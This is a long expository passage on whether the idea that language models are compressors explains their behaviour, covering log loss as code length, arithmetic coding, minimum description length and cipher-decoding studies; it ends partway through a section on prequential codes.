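# Does calling language models compressors explain what they do?

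## The claim, the objection and the terms both use

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the network assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text.

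Some researchers hold that this makes the network a compressor, like the programs that produce zip files and JPEG images, and that compression explains why it can handle questions that weren't in its training data, why it can reason as far as it can, and why it sometimes states falsehoods with confidence. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes compression as a popular recent perspective on their success. Others answer that "compression" is only another name for what training does. They disagree partly because authors use the word for several things, so this section defines the terms first.

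### Log loss and code length

Training reduces the *log loss*, which many papers call next-token loss or cross-entropy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over a text. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token's loss is 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, 2 bits at 1/4, 4 bits at 1/16, and 0 at probability 1. If four successive tokens had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16, their losses add up to 8 bits, so the log loss on that snippet is 2 bits per token. A network that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 65,536 tokens would have a log loss of 16 bits per token.

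These are bits in the ordinary sense of computer storage. The *code length* of a text is the number of bits needed to store it so that someone who has the model can recover it exactly. A technique called arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to produce a code almost exactly as long as the summed log loss, so lowering the log loss shortens the code by about the same amount. The four tokens above take about 8 bits to store.

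That code is *lossless*, meaning that the original can be recovered bit for bit, as with a zip file. *Lossy* compression, such as JPEG for photographs or MP3 for music, stores less data than exact recovery requires and allows a measured amount of error.

A network trained only on text is a *base model*. Before releasing it as a chatbot, companies train it further on instructions, preferences or rewards, which is called *post-training*. The identity between log loss and code length applies to the first stage. Post-training aims at something other than predicting text, so the base model's objective is not enough to support a claim about how a chatbot behaves.

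### Four claims under one word

The version of the claim best known to the public comes from a magazine essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). Chiang asks the reader to imagine saving all the text on the Web to a private server that has one per cent of the space required. The text can't be stored exactly, so the server stores statistical regularities and later uses them to rebuild the gist. He suggests that ChatGPT is roughly this kind of compressed copy. On this view, its *hallucinations* (fluent, confident statements that are false or unsupported) are compression artifacts. Chiang compares them to a fault that workers at a German construction company noticed in 2013. Their Xerox photocopier had classed three room labels on a floor plan as similar enough to store only one, so it printed 14.13 square metres for all three rooms, although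 two were larger. The limit in this picture is storage, which later work calls *capacity*, the number of bits of information about its training data that a model's weights can hold.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) use "compression" to mean lossless compression, which allows the original file to be recovered exactly. They combined trained models with an arithmetic coder and measured how much files shrank. Meta's Llama 2 reduced a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size, not counting the size of the model itself, while the standard program gzip reduced it to 32.3 per cent. The method also works on files outside the training data, and the team used models trained mainly on text to compress images and recorded speech. They also make the broader claim that a model that compresses well generalizes well.

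This only appears to contradict Chiang, who writes that models like ChatGPT do not compress losslessly because they fail to reproduce the original text. A chatbot answering from memory has only its weights, while Delétang and colleagues' decoder also has the code, the extra bits that identify each token the model could not predict with certainty. The same network can therefore be a lossy store of its training text and part of a lossless compressor for any text.

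A third meaning comes from the theory of computation. In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute, transcribed in the post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started from an ideal compressor that replaces a file with the shortest program that outputs it. The length of that program is the file's *Kolmogorov complexity*, which no procedure can compute in general. He argued that large networks trained in the usual way approximate this ideal, and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarizes his case the same way. Under this meaning, the program must be short as well as the leftover data, so the model's *description length* also matters. This is the number of bits needed to specify the model itself under a stated encoding. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) uses a similar division, putting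 reusable regularities in the shared model description and leaving whatever is peculiar to one sample in the remaining code.

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are best seen as lossy compression. They distinguish this from the question Delétang and colleagues asked, which was how well a model compresses files. The 2026 paper examines the information a network discards as it processes a passage. The network builds internal representations, which are long lists of numbers, and the researchers estimate how much these retain about the tokens going in and how much about the tokens to come. In their sense, a well-compressed representation keeps only what helps prediction. Conklin's companion essay for general readers, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, also describes trillions of tokens squeezed into billions of weights. This is compression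 in Chiang's sense, and it is a different quantity, because a network might drop most of what it reads in a given passage and still have memorized a good deal of its training text.

The *compression account* is the view that language models behave as they do because they compress their training data. "Compression" can refer to short codes for data, limited storage, short descriptions of the model, or discarded information. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another.

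### The charge of empty explanation

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, examiners ask a medical candidate why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it contains a dormitive power, and they applaud. The answer is true but explains nothing, because "dormitive power" only names whatever in opium makes people sleep.

The claim that a language model generalizes because it compresses text well looks either false or circular, depending on which text is meant. Training minimizes log loss, which is code length per token, so saying that a model compresses a text well is the same as saying that it has a low log loss on that text. If the text is the training data, the claim is false as it stands. A giant lookup table holding that data verbatim gives every token in it probability 1, and so encodes it with a code of almost no length, but the table is useless on any other text. If the text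 is new, the claim is circular, because a low log loss on new text is what statisticians mean by generalizing. One can rule out the lookup table by counting its size as part of the code length, but the claim is then about the model's description length, which log loss does not measure.

A loose definition of "lossy" does not explain hallucination either. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, a reply to Chiang, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho accepts that language models are lossy compressors. He defines "lossy" as any mismatch between the true distribution of text and the model's, so every imperfect model is lossy. Cho also points out that when a model gives high probability to something absent from the original data, people often call it hallucination, and that the same mismatch is central to generalization. Because lossiness in this sense is common to all these models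 and covers both their successes and their failures, it cannot by itself explain why a model succeeds in one case and fails in another. Cho concludes that the question worth asking is which ingredients of these models produce the desirable kind of generalization, and how.

The law professor Matthew Sag makes a related complaint in *The Fallacy of Compression*: "Calling it compression tells you nothing". He is disputing the copyright argument that a model holds its training data the way an MP3 holds a song. He accepts that the label is technically accurate but objects that it doesn't specify how much detail the model has learned or what it has discarded. An MP3 encoder discards the same categories of sound from every file, whereas language models memorize unevenly, and nobody can predict which works they will retain. This is a stronger objection to Chiang's analogy than to equating log loss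 with code length.

Defenders of the account concede a fair amount. In the talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever said that his central claim could be made about prediction instead, but that he finds it more intuitive in terms of compression. He also said that one can explain the behaviour of GPT models without mentioning compression, by saying that they learn the conditional distribution of text on the internet. Conklin writes that seeing a language model as a compression of its data is "implicit in the very idea of a 'model'", and that the measurements are the new part of his team's work.

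The compression account therefore has to explain more than a baseline, the *loss-only account*, which is whatever follows from the model having been trained to minimize log loss on its data, with no further claim about compression. This baseline is easily confused with a much stronger view, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls deflationary. On that view, because models only learn to predict tokens, they must do it by superficial word statistics, without any understanding. The training objective doesn't imply this, because it determines what the network is rewarded for but not how the network achieves it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the corresponding point against Chiang, that compression may be the mechanism by which a model forms the representations that guide its behaviour. The fact that a model compresses is an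 equally weak argument for and against its understanding.

### When a restatement explains

A restatement can be useful. Fermat's principle, roughly that light takes the quickest path, yields both the law of reflection and the law of refraction. Physicists already knew both laws, but they can now derive them from one principle, which also applies to lenses that nobody has built yet. Unificationist philosophers of science, such as Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, connect understanding with explanations that unify. According to the summary in *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert hold that people understand a set of phenomena better when they can explain all of it from fewer separate assumptions. By that standard, the compression account explains something if seemingly unrelated facts about language models follow from it, or if it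 leads someone to a fact they would otherwise have missed. Delétang and colleagues claim that it does, reporting new insights into scaling laws, tokenization and learning from examples in the prompt.

Queloz and Beckmann also identify a limit to the reply. Johannes Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could have compressed the same records by abbreviating the recurring terms. Either method would have shortened the catalogue, but only Kepler's could be used to predict where Venus would be. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because very different structures can shorten the same data, so we can't infer which structure a compressor found from the fact that it compresses. For language models, the question is whether a network has picked up regularities in the world that the text describes or only regularities in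 the wording. Calling a model a compressor therefore begins to explain what it does, but the explanation is incomplete until someone identifies the structure the model found.

### The equal-loss comparison

A claim about compression goes beyond the training objective if it has different consequences for two models with the same log loss on the same text. Otherwise, the loss-only account already covers it.

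In a toy language, for example, each sentence is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's: *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on. Two models that have learned it perfectly output identical probabilities after every beginning that can occur in the language, so they have the same log loss and produce codes of the same length. They can still differ on *abaa*, which no sentence of the language begins with. The first model might add *bb* and stop, which makes the numbers of a's and b's equal, while the second might continue with a string of a's. Training on log loss could not have distinguished the two, because that beginning never comes up and so adds nothing to the loss.

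Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues ran this experiment in *Position* (2024) with a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They gave it impossible beginnings eight letters long and counted how often its completion still had equal numbers of a's and b's. The trained network succeeded in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained one never did. They then trained two more models with an extra signal, helpful in one case and deliberately misleading in the other. All three trained models reached the same minimal loss on test text, but their success rates on the impossible beginnings differed widely. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 per cent to inductive biases, which are tendencies of the network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others.

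A second result in the same paper addresses the objection that this depends on prompts of probability exactly zero, which hardly exist for a model of ordinary language. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For a simplified kind of training text, Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model's average code length can be arbitrarily close to the best possible while the model still gives the wrong answer once the prompt is long enough. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training ever produces one. Still, it means that we can't infer that a model has the ability from its nearly optimal code length alone.

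Three of the four meanings of compression can distinguish two models with equal loss. The exception is short codes for data, because models with equal loss produce equally long codes by construction. One of the toy models may have a shorter description than the other, and if training tends to produce the shorter one, that would be a discovery about training that can't be derived from the loss. Two networks with the same loss may also keep different amounts of information about their input, or have different capacities for storing facts. These are hypotheses that could turn out to be false.

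The comparison is limited, because a claim can follow strictly from the objective and still be surprising and useful, as theorems are. The equivalence of prediction and compression runs in both directions, so Delétang and colleagues could use gzip to generate new data, which few of its users would have expected. The equivalence also has a condition that took much longer to state. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good language models correspond to good compressors of a restricted, "monotone" type, and offers this as the reason language models make excellent file compressors while file compressors make poor language models. Both results are useful, but neither distinguishes between two models with equal loss, so neither can explain why one of those models balances its letters and the other does not.

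## Why next-token loss is already a code length

The equality between log loss and code length depends on arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s. A three-token example is enough to show how it works.

### Coding three tokens by hand

If each word in "The kettle boiled" is one token, a model might give "The" a probability of 0.5 at the start of a text, "kettle" 0.25 after "The", and "boiled" 0.8 after "The kettle". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, in a fixed order, giving each token a part as wide as its probability. "The" gets half of the interval, say from 0 to 0.5. The encoder keeps that part, runs the model again with "The" as the text so far, and divides the part in proportion to the new probabilities. It then keeps the part for "kettle" and repeats the process for "boiled".

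| Token | Probability | Interval that remains | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| kettle | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 |
| boiled | 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.1 |

The width of the last interval is the product of the three probabilities, 0.1, the probability the model gives to the whole text. Any number inside this interval identifies the text, so the encoder looks for one with few binary digits. The first binary digit after the point selects half of the original interval, and each further digit halves the selected piece. The digits 010 select the piece from 0.25 to 0.375, which extends past the end of the last interval at 0.35, so the same digits could also begin the code for a different text. The digits 0100 select the piece from 0.25 to 0.3125, which lies wholly inside the last interval, so the code for "The kettle boiled" is 0100.

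The ideal code length is the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.1, or about 3.32 bits, which is also the sum of the three losses (1, 2 and 0.32). The actual code has 4 bits because its length must be a whole number. This rounding happens only once per text and adds less than two bits, whatever the text's length. Methods that give every token its own string of digits have to round at each token, so they would use at least one bit for "boiled".

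To decode, the receiver needs the same model. The digits 0100 stand for 0.25. The receiver runs the model on an empty text, divides the interval exactly as the encoder did, and finds 0.25 in the stretch that belongs to "The". It then runs the model on "The", divides that stretch the same way, and gets "kettle". A third round gives "boiled". An end marker or a stated length tells the receiver when to stop. The encoder doesn't send the probabilities, because the receiver recomputes them. The four bits do not include the bits needed to supply the model.

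If a second model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.5, the final interval is twice as wide, at 0.2, and the ideal code length falls to 2.32 bits. Doubling the probability of any token that occurs shortens the ideal code by exactly one bit.

### The part of the code that training can shorten

On average the code can't shrink below a certain length. Write P(x) for the probability that a source, such as the Web, produces the text x, and Q(x) for the probability the model gives it. The ideal code for x has −log₂ Q(x) bits. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) inside the logarithm splits this into two terms:

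−log₂ Q(x) = −log₂ P(x) + log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

Averaging both sides over texts, each weighted by how often the source produces it, gives

expected code length = entropy of the text + divergence between the text's distribution and the model's.

The *entropy* is the average of −log₂ P(x) and depends only on the source. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can have a shorter average length. The second term, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average number of extra bits needed when the code uses the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For example, a source that produces "yes" and "no" equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. If a model assigns a probability of 1/4 to "yes" and 3/4 to "no", the code uses 2 bits for each "yes" and about 0.42 for each "no". The average is about 1.21 bits,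 so the divergence is about 0.21 bits.

Training can change only the divergence. Nobody knows the exact entropy of written English, so we can't tell from a model's log loss how far the model is from perfect. But the difference between two models' average losses on the same source equals the difference between their divergences. Because the loss is an average, errors count in proportion to how often the source produces the text they occur in. A model can waste many bits on a kind of text that appears once in a billion tokens with almost no effect on its average.

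### Generating text with gzip

Delétang and colleagues turn gzip or any other compressor into a text generator by defining the probability of the next symbol by how much it lengthens the compressed file. A symbol that adds one bit gets a probability of 1/2, and one that adds six bits gets 1/64. A program can rescale these probabilities if they don't sum to 1, then draw symbols one at a time, as a chatbot does.

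Delétang and colleagues generated text with gzip and with Chinchilla 70B, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They gave each system 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, ending with the words "he or", and had it produce the next 100 bytes. The gzip samples contain strings such as "thformp0iufoof". One of Chinchilla's begins "she may use either title, but the hereditary peerage is considered to be superior". For photographs, the researchers gave both systems the left half of each row of pixels and had them generate the right half. Both systems' completions were incoherent, but Chinchilla's were much less noisy.

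Delétang and colleagues point out that the test is a little unfair to gzip, which saves space by spotting repeated strings several bytes long. A procedure that extends the text one byte at a time misses these repeats. They also note that theory gives no strong guarantee that a good compression rate produces good samples, because small errors build up as a model continues from its own output.

The identity between log loss and code length also holds for gzip, an untrained network with random weights, and a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous two words. Each assigns probabilities to text and therefore defines a code. Calling a system a compressor doesn't explain why one produced "thformp0iufoof" and another wrote about hereditary peerages, because the description is true of both.

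It also doesn't help much to call the capable system a *good* compressor without specifying what data it compresses well. No lossless method can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Delétang and colleagues trained small transformers on Wikipedia text alone. The smallest, with 200,000 parameters, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 30.9 per cent of its size but expanded photographs to 194.0 per cent. A version sixteen times larger did better on Wikipedia (17.0 per cent) and worse on photographs (215.8 per cent). Much larger models also do badly on some data. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested popular language models on randomly generated formal languages, which could not have been in their training data, and found that they did worse than simple language-model baselines. Once the data are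 specified, the claim that a model compresses them well is again only a claim about its log loss.

### The result with photographs and speech

The best-known finding in Delétang and colleagues' paper looks like an exception. They used Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, to compress patches of ImageNet photographs and LibriSpeech recordings of people reading aloud. The model accepts only text characters, so the team turned each greyscale pixel or sound sample into a character and separately stored the one bit that didn't fit. The abstract gives the compressed size as 43.4 per cent of the original for photographs and 16.4 per cent for speech. The results table in the same version gives 48.0 and 21.0 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even the table's figures beat those of every conventional program it lists, including PNG, designed for images, and FLAC, designed for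 audio. The best conventional figures were 57.9 per cent for photographs and 29.9 per cent for speech. None of these percentages includes the size of the model, which for Chinchilla is many times the size of the data.

Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's ability to compress images and audio to in-context learning. The model's weights stay fixed while it compresses, but its prediction for each byte depends on the preceding bytes, up to 2,048 in this experiment. They found that compression generally improved along each stretch, as it would if the model were picking up the local statistics of a photograph or a voice. They consider it possible, but unlikely, that the training text contained some images or audio encoded as characters.

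It is hard to see how the compression account could have predicted that Chinchilla would compress photographs to 48.0 per cent of their original size. The identity between code length and log loss guarantees that the size of a compressed photograph will match the model's log loss on its pixels, but not that the loss will be low. It holds equally well for the small transformer, which compressed photographs to 194.0 per cent of their original size. Delétang and colleagues themselves introduce the Chinchilla finding with the word "surprisingly". They measured something new about Chinchilla, but in-context learning explains the result.

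A stronger version of the account would make predictions. Delétang and colleagues describe Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which mixes the forecasts of every possible prediction program and gives more weight to shorter programs. On any source whose regularities a program can capture, its total code length exceeds that of the best such program by no more than a fixed number of bits. If large language models approximate this ideal, they should cope with photographs, speech and randomly generated formal languages, but simple baselines beat them on the formal languages. That result doesn't refute the stronger version, since the fixed number of bits may be large compared with a short test. But the prediction depends on a claim about short descriptions of programs, which the equality of loss and code length does not support.

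The paper shows that thinking about compression can suggest an experiment. Someone who thinks of Chinchilla as a predictor of English has little reason to give it a voice recording. Thinking about compression is therefore useful for finding facts, though not for explaining them.

### Deriving failures from the objective

The loss-only account has produced predictions of its own, and they set a demanding standard. The argument first appeared in a preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). *Autoregression* here means predicting the next word from the words before it. The journal version, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, starts from what the model has to do, which is to find a probable output given an input. By Bayes' rule, the best output is the one that maximizes

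P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor, the *likelihood*, measures how well the input fits a proposed output. The second, the *prior*, measures how common that output is as text, regardless of the input.

The prior can affect a trained network's output even when a task has only one right answer. In a *shift cipher*, the writer replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so each coded message has a single correct decoding. If the network's estimates were perfect, every other output would have zero likelihood and the prior wouldn't matter. They never are, so several outputs keep some likelihood and the prior helps to decide between them. Suppose a coded sentence contains the word "chanted", and the model's likelihoods favour "chanted" over "changed" by nine to one. If "their names were changed for security reasons" is a hundred times more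 common than the same sentence with "chanted", the wrong word wins by about eleven to one. These odds are invented, but GPT-4 made exactly this substitution in McCoy and colleagues' tests. On sentences designed to elicit this kind of error, it produced the more common sentence more often than the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues predict from this analysis that accuracy will rise with the probability of the correct output, even where probability is irrelevant to the task. They also expect it to rise with the frequency of the task in the training text, because a model trained on few examples of a task will have noisier likelihoods. They expect the probability of the input to matter less often, mainly where the model can't answer unless that particular input appeared in its training text.

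"Embers of Autoregression" tested five models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, on eleven tasks. The cipher tasks used ordinary sentences ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"), grammatical but odd ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and scrambled versions of the odd ones, all encoded in rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the most probable sentences and 13 per cent of the least probable. Because the scrambled sentences contain the same words as the odd ones, trouble with unfamiliar words can't explain any drop between those two sets.

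Changing the shift had an even larger effect. Decoding is equally simple for all 25 shifts, but a count of Web text showed that people mostly use 1, 3 and 13. Internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages on each of these three shifts and fewer than 3 per cent on each of the others. On a shift of 10, it once returned "To be or not to be" in place of a sentence about a university professor. This fits the analysis, because a model with no usable likelihood can rely only on its prior, and famous quotations have a high prior probability.

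Most of the other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53 per cent when it was improbable. It handled the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit much better than a similar formula with no everyday use. The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks, but it had a large effect when models had to give a public figure's birthday, which nobody can work out from the name. Claude 3 was a partial exception, since it decoded some rare shifts well and the probability of the answer had no significant effect on its acronyms.

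This derivation depends on the model being imperfect as well as on the objective. A model with zero divergence would match the source exactly, so any sensitivity to probability beyond what the text itself shows must come from error. The divergence weights errors by frequency, which helps explain where they remain. Mistakes on rot-12 add almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to remove them. McCoy and colleagues also concede that other objectives would produce these effects, since any system that models the distribution of text should be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any statistical learner should be sensitive to the frequency of tasks.

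A defender of the compression account can describe all this in bits, with common sentences getting short codes and rare ones getting long codes. That description is accurate, but it yields the same predictions. To add to the explanation, the compression account needs a new prediction that is equally precise.

### Reasoning models and later systems

These results come from older models, but a similar pattern appeared in OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. OpenAI also trained o1 by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate text written before the answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent on the least probable sentences to 92 per cent on the most probable.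 It also tended to write longer chains of thought when the correct answer was improbable.

The effect of task frequency became harder to find. On the original tests, o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of a task, but some of its scores were so close to perfect that they could not show a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. With improbable sentences, it decoded rot-13 better than rot-12. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first (99.9 against 100 per cent), but used far more text for the second letters. McCoy and colleagues consider both the improvement and the remaining sensitivity to be expected of a system trained for reasoning on top of next-word prediction.

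Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, which they tested in December 2024. When told the shift, GPT-4o decoded 100 per cent of messages made of real words and 28 per cent of those made of nonsense words at shift 3, 80 and 40 per cent at shift 6, and 68 and 32 per cent at shift 9. With just 25 messages of each kind per shift, the smaller differences mean little, but GPT-4o did better on real words at every shift. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorized how certain words look in cipher. It is unlikely that the model simply lacked the rule, because when they asked for a table of letter substitutions along with the answer, its readable tables were all correct, for nonsense as well as for real words, and it still got nearly all the nonsense messages wrong.

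Evidence on newer systems is less direct. According to a blog post by Invent with Python (2026), OpenAI's Instant 5.2 took seven seconds to read a rot-13 message asking it to call the writer Christopher. This is the easy case, because the cipher is common and the sentence is ordinary. *Rashid* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 recovered almost none of the original wording of enciphered passages, but the model also had to guess the language and the cipher. In *CipherBank* (2025), which includes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, names caused many of the errors on two of the ciphers. This fits the prediction, since names are hard to guess from context, but the benchmark didn't vary the probability of the answer while holding the rest constant.

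Tests of grammar come closer to a controlled comparison. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that language models became sharply worse at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones as the words became rarer. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) found a more uneven pattern among base models. When the models had to answer yes or no, their average accuracy on one test of passive sentences fell from 91.4 per cent with common words to 76.2 per cent with the rarest. Accuracy on some other constructions did not fall when it was measured by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the correct and incorrect sentences.

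None of these tests compares probable with improbable cipher messages on a 2026 frontier model, so we shouldn't assume the gap is still there. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that every researcher interviewed, critics included, accepted that failures found in some reasoning models may not carry over to the newest ones. Models that can run code can avoid the problem with a few lines of Python, which decode any shift equally well. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed this informally with a version of GPT-4. Their claim was that improbable cases are harder than probable ones, which can't be tested on a model that gets everything right.

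The loss-only account also does not fully explain how a task's frequency affects learning. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) mixed examples of an extra task into the training text at controlled rates and compared models of different sizes at points where they had the same general language-modelling loss. When the task was fairly common, size made little difference to how well they had learned it. When it appeared only once per training batch, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the larger models had a lower loss on the task, while the smaller ones stopped improving one after another. The objective explains why a rare task is hard to learn, but not why two models with the same overall loss should differ on it. The paper's hypothesis is that the difference comes from how much a network can hold and from interference between the things it learns. This explanation is about capacity, one of the other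 meanings of "compression".

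## Counting the bits of the model as well as the data

The *minimum description length* rule closes the loophole of the verbatim lookup table by counting the model as well as the encoded data. The rule is to choose the model that minimizes

L(model) + L(data given model).

The first term is the model's description length, and the second is the code length of the data.

Suppose 1,000 tosses of a coin come up heads 900 times. A model that treats the coin as fair takes almost no bits to describe, but it needs 1 bit to encode each toss, or 1,000 bits in all. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.90 needs about 7 bits to state that probability to two decimal places and about 469 bits to encode the tosses, for a total of about 476. A table listing every toss in order takes 1,000 bits to describe and no further bits to encode the data. If we looked only at the log loss on these tosses, we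 would choose the table. Minimizing the total bits for the model and the data selects the 0.90 model, which is also the best guide to the next toss.

Two models with the same log loss can differ in L(model), so the rule goes beyond the training objective. But the rule is hard to apply because a neural network can be encoded in many ways, which give vastly different values of L(model).

### Sending the weights

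A *two-part code* sends the model first and then the data encoded with it. Besides the raw compression rates, Delétang and colleagues report adjusted rates that follow this scheme. They store each weight in two bytes, so the 7 billion weights of Llama 2 7B take up 14 gigabytes. For one gigabyte of Wikipedia, as a percentage of the original size, they found:

| Compressor | Data only | Data and model |
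|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The two best compressors become the two worst once their weights are counted. The small transformer comes out ahead, though it had the advantage of being trained on the first tenth of the same file.

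Llama's weights take up 14 gigabytes however long the text is, so a long enough text could make up for them. Llama saves 0.141 gigabytes more than LZMA2 on each gigabyte of Wikipedia. If both rates held, Llama's total, including its weights, would be smaller than LZMA2's only beyond about 99 gigabytes of text (14 divided by 0.141). This comparison slightly disadvantages Llama, which read the file in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes while LZMA2 had the whole file. LZMA2 compresses pieces of that size only to 50.0 per cent of their original size, which lowers the break-even point to about 34 gigabytes. Chinchilla 70B has 126 gigabytes more weights than Chinchilla 7B and improves the raw rate from 10.2 to 8.3 per cent, so it would need some 6.6 terabytes of text before its total fell below the smaller model's.

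Each amount of data therefore has a best model size. Delétang and colleagues confirmed this with transformers of various sizes and Wikipedia extracts of various lengths. For every extract, the adjusted rate improved as the model grew, up to a point, and then got worse. The best model size was larger for longer extracts. They present this as a new insight into scaling, because log loss doesn't include model size. It is a real but modest addition. The turning point appears because the total includes a term that grows with every weight. We can use it to choose a model for storing a given file, but not to predict how any of these models will behave.

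The 14-gigabyte figure also depends on storing each weight in two bytes. General-purpose compression programs can't shrink the weights much. For a transformer with 38 million weights, gzip reduced them to 92.2 per cent of their original size and LZMA2 to 89.1 per cent. Another encoding might be far shorter, and no procedure can find the shortest one in general. The adjusted rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate that the shortest encoding of the model would give.

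One way around the problem is to train models so small that they save more bits on an ordinary file than their weights take up. For *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers with at most about 20 million weights on 165 gigabytes of text, mainly Wikipedia, with books, patents and scientific papers. They then used the models to compress a gigabyte of Reddit posts, a kind of text the models had not trained on. With the weights included, the best model reduced the posts to 21.7 per cent of their size, against 28.6 for LZMA2 and 39.4 for gzip. Models trained on sound and on photographs also did well with their weights counted, and the sound model beat FLAC. According to the abstract, the image format JPEG XL was beaten too, but JPEG XL is ahead in the results table, at 26.0 per cent against 28.5.

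However, these small models compress well only the kinds of data they trained on. Those trained only on text failed to beat the standard programs on photographs or speech, whereas Chinchilla beat them if its weights aren't counted. Models trained on a mixture of text, images and sound compressed all three almost as well as the specialized models did, but training on one kind of data did little to help them compress another. For compressing text, training on 33 gigabytes of text alone worked better than training on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus the same amount of images or sound. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues see a qualitative difference here between small and very large models. This difference makes it harder to use short two-part codes to explain why large language models cope with unfamiliar kinds of data, because on a gigabyte of data the models with the short codes are the small ones,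 which cope poorly with unfamiliar kinds.

### Sending the training recipe instead

The receiver needs the trained network, but the sender doesn't have to transmit its weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, apply an older idea from statistics, the *prequential code* (short for "predictive sequential"), to neural networks. Their main example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Alice and Bob both have the photographs, but only Alice has the labels. Listing the labels plainly would take 166,000 bits. She can do better as follows:

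1. They agree on a network design, its starting weights, a training procedure and a seed for any random choices.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first few photographs in plain form.
3. Both of them train the network on the labels sent so far. Because every step is fixed in advance, they end up with identical networks.
4. Alice encodes the next block of labels with her network, and Bob decodes it with his.
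5. They add that block to the training data, train again and carry on until no labels are left.

Bob ends up with all the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent any weights. The total message length is the size of the training program plus the sum of the network's log losses on each block when it arrived.

This code took 45,300 bits, 27 per cent as many as the plain list, using a network that went on to classify about 93 per cent of new photographs correctly. A two-part code that sends the weights of a similarly accurate network at 32 bits each takes more than 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as many as the plain list. Blier and Ollivier conclude that a large number of parameters is no obstacle to compression.

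When a language model reads each piece of its training text only once, adding up the losses in its training log gives the prequential cost, because each batch is new to the model when its loss is recorded. The table shows this calculation for two invented models, each with a billion weights and trained on the same billion tokens. Losses are in bits per token.

| Tokens, in order of arrival | Slower model: loss | Slower model: total bits | Faster model: loss | Faster model: total bits |
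|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 million | 8.0 | 0.80 billion | 6.0 | 0.60 billion |
| Next 200 million | 5.0 | 1.00 billion | 4.0 | 0.80 billion |
| Next 300 million | 4.0 | 1.20 billion | 3.5 | 1.05 billion |
| Last 400 million | 3.5 | 1.40 billion | 3.5 | 1.40 billion |
| All | | 4.40 billion | | 3.85 billion |

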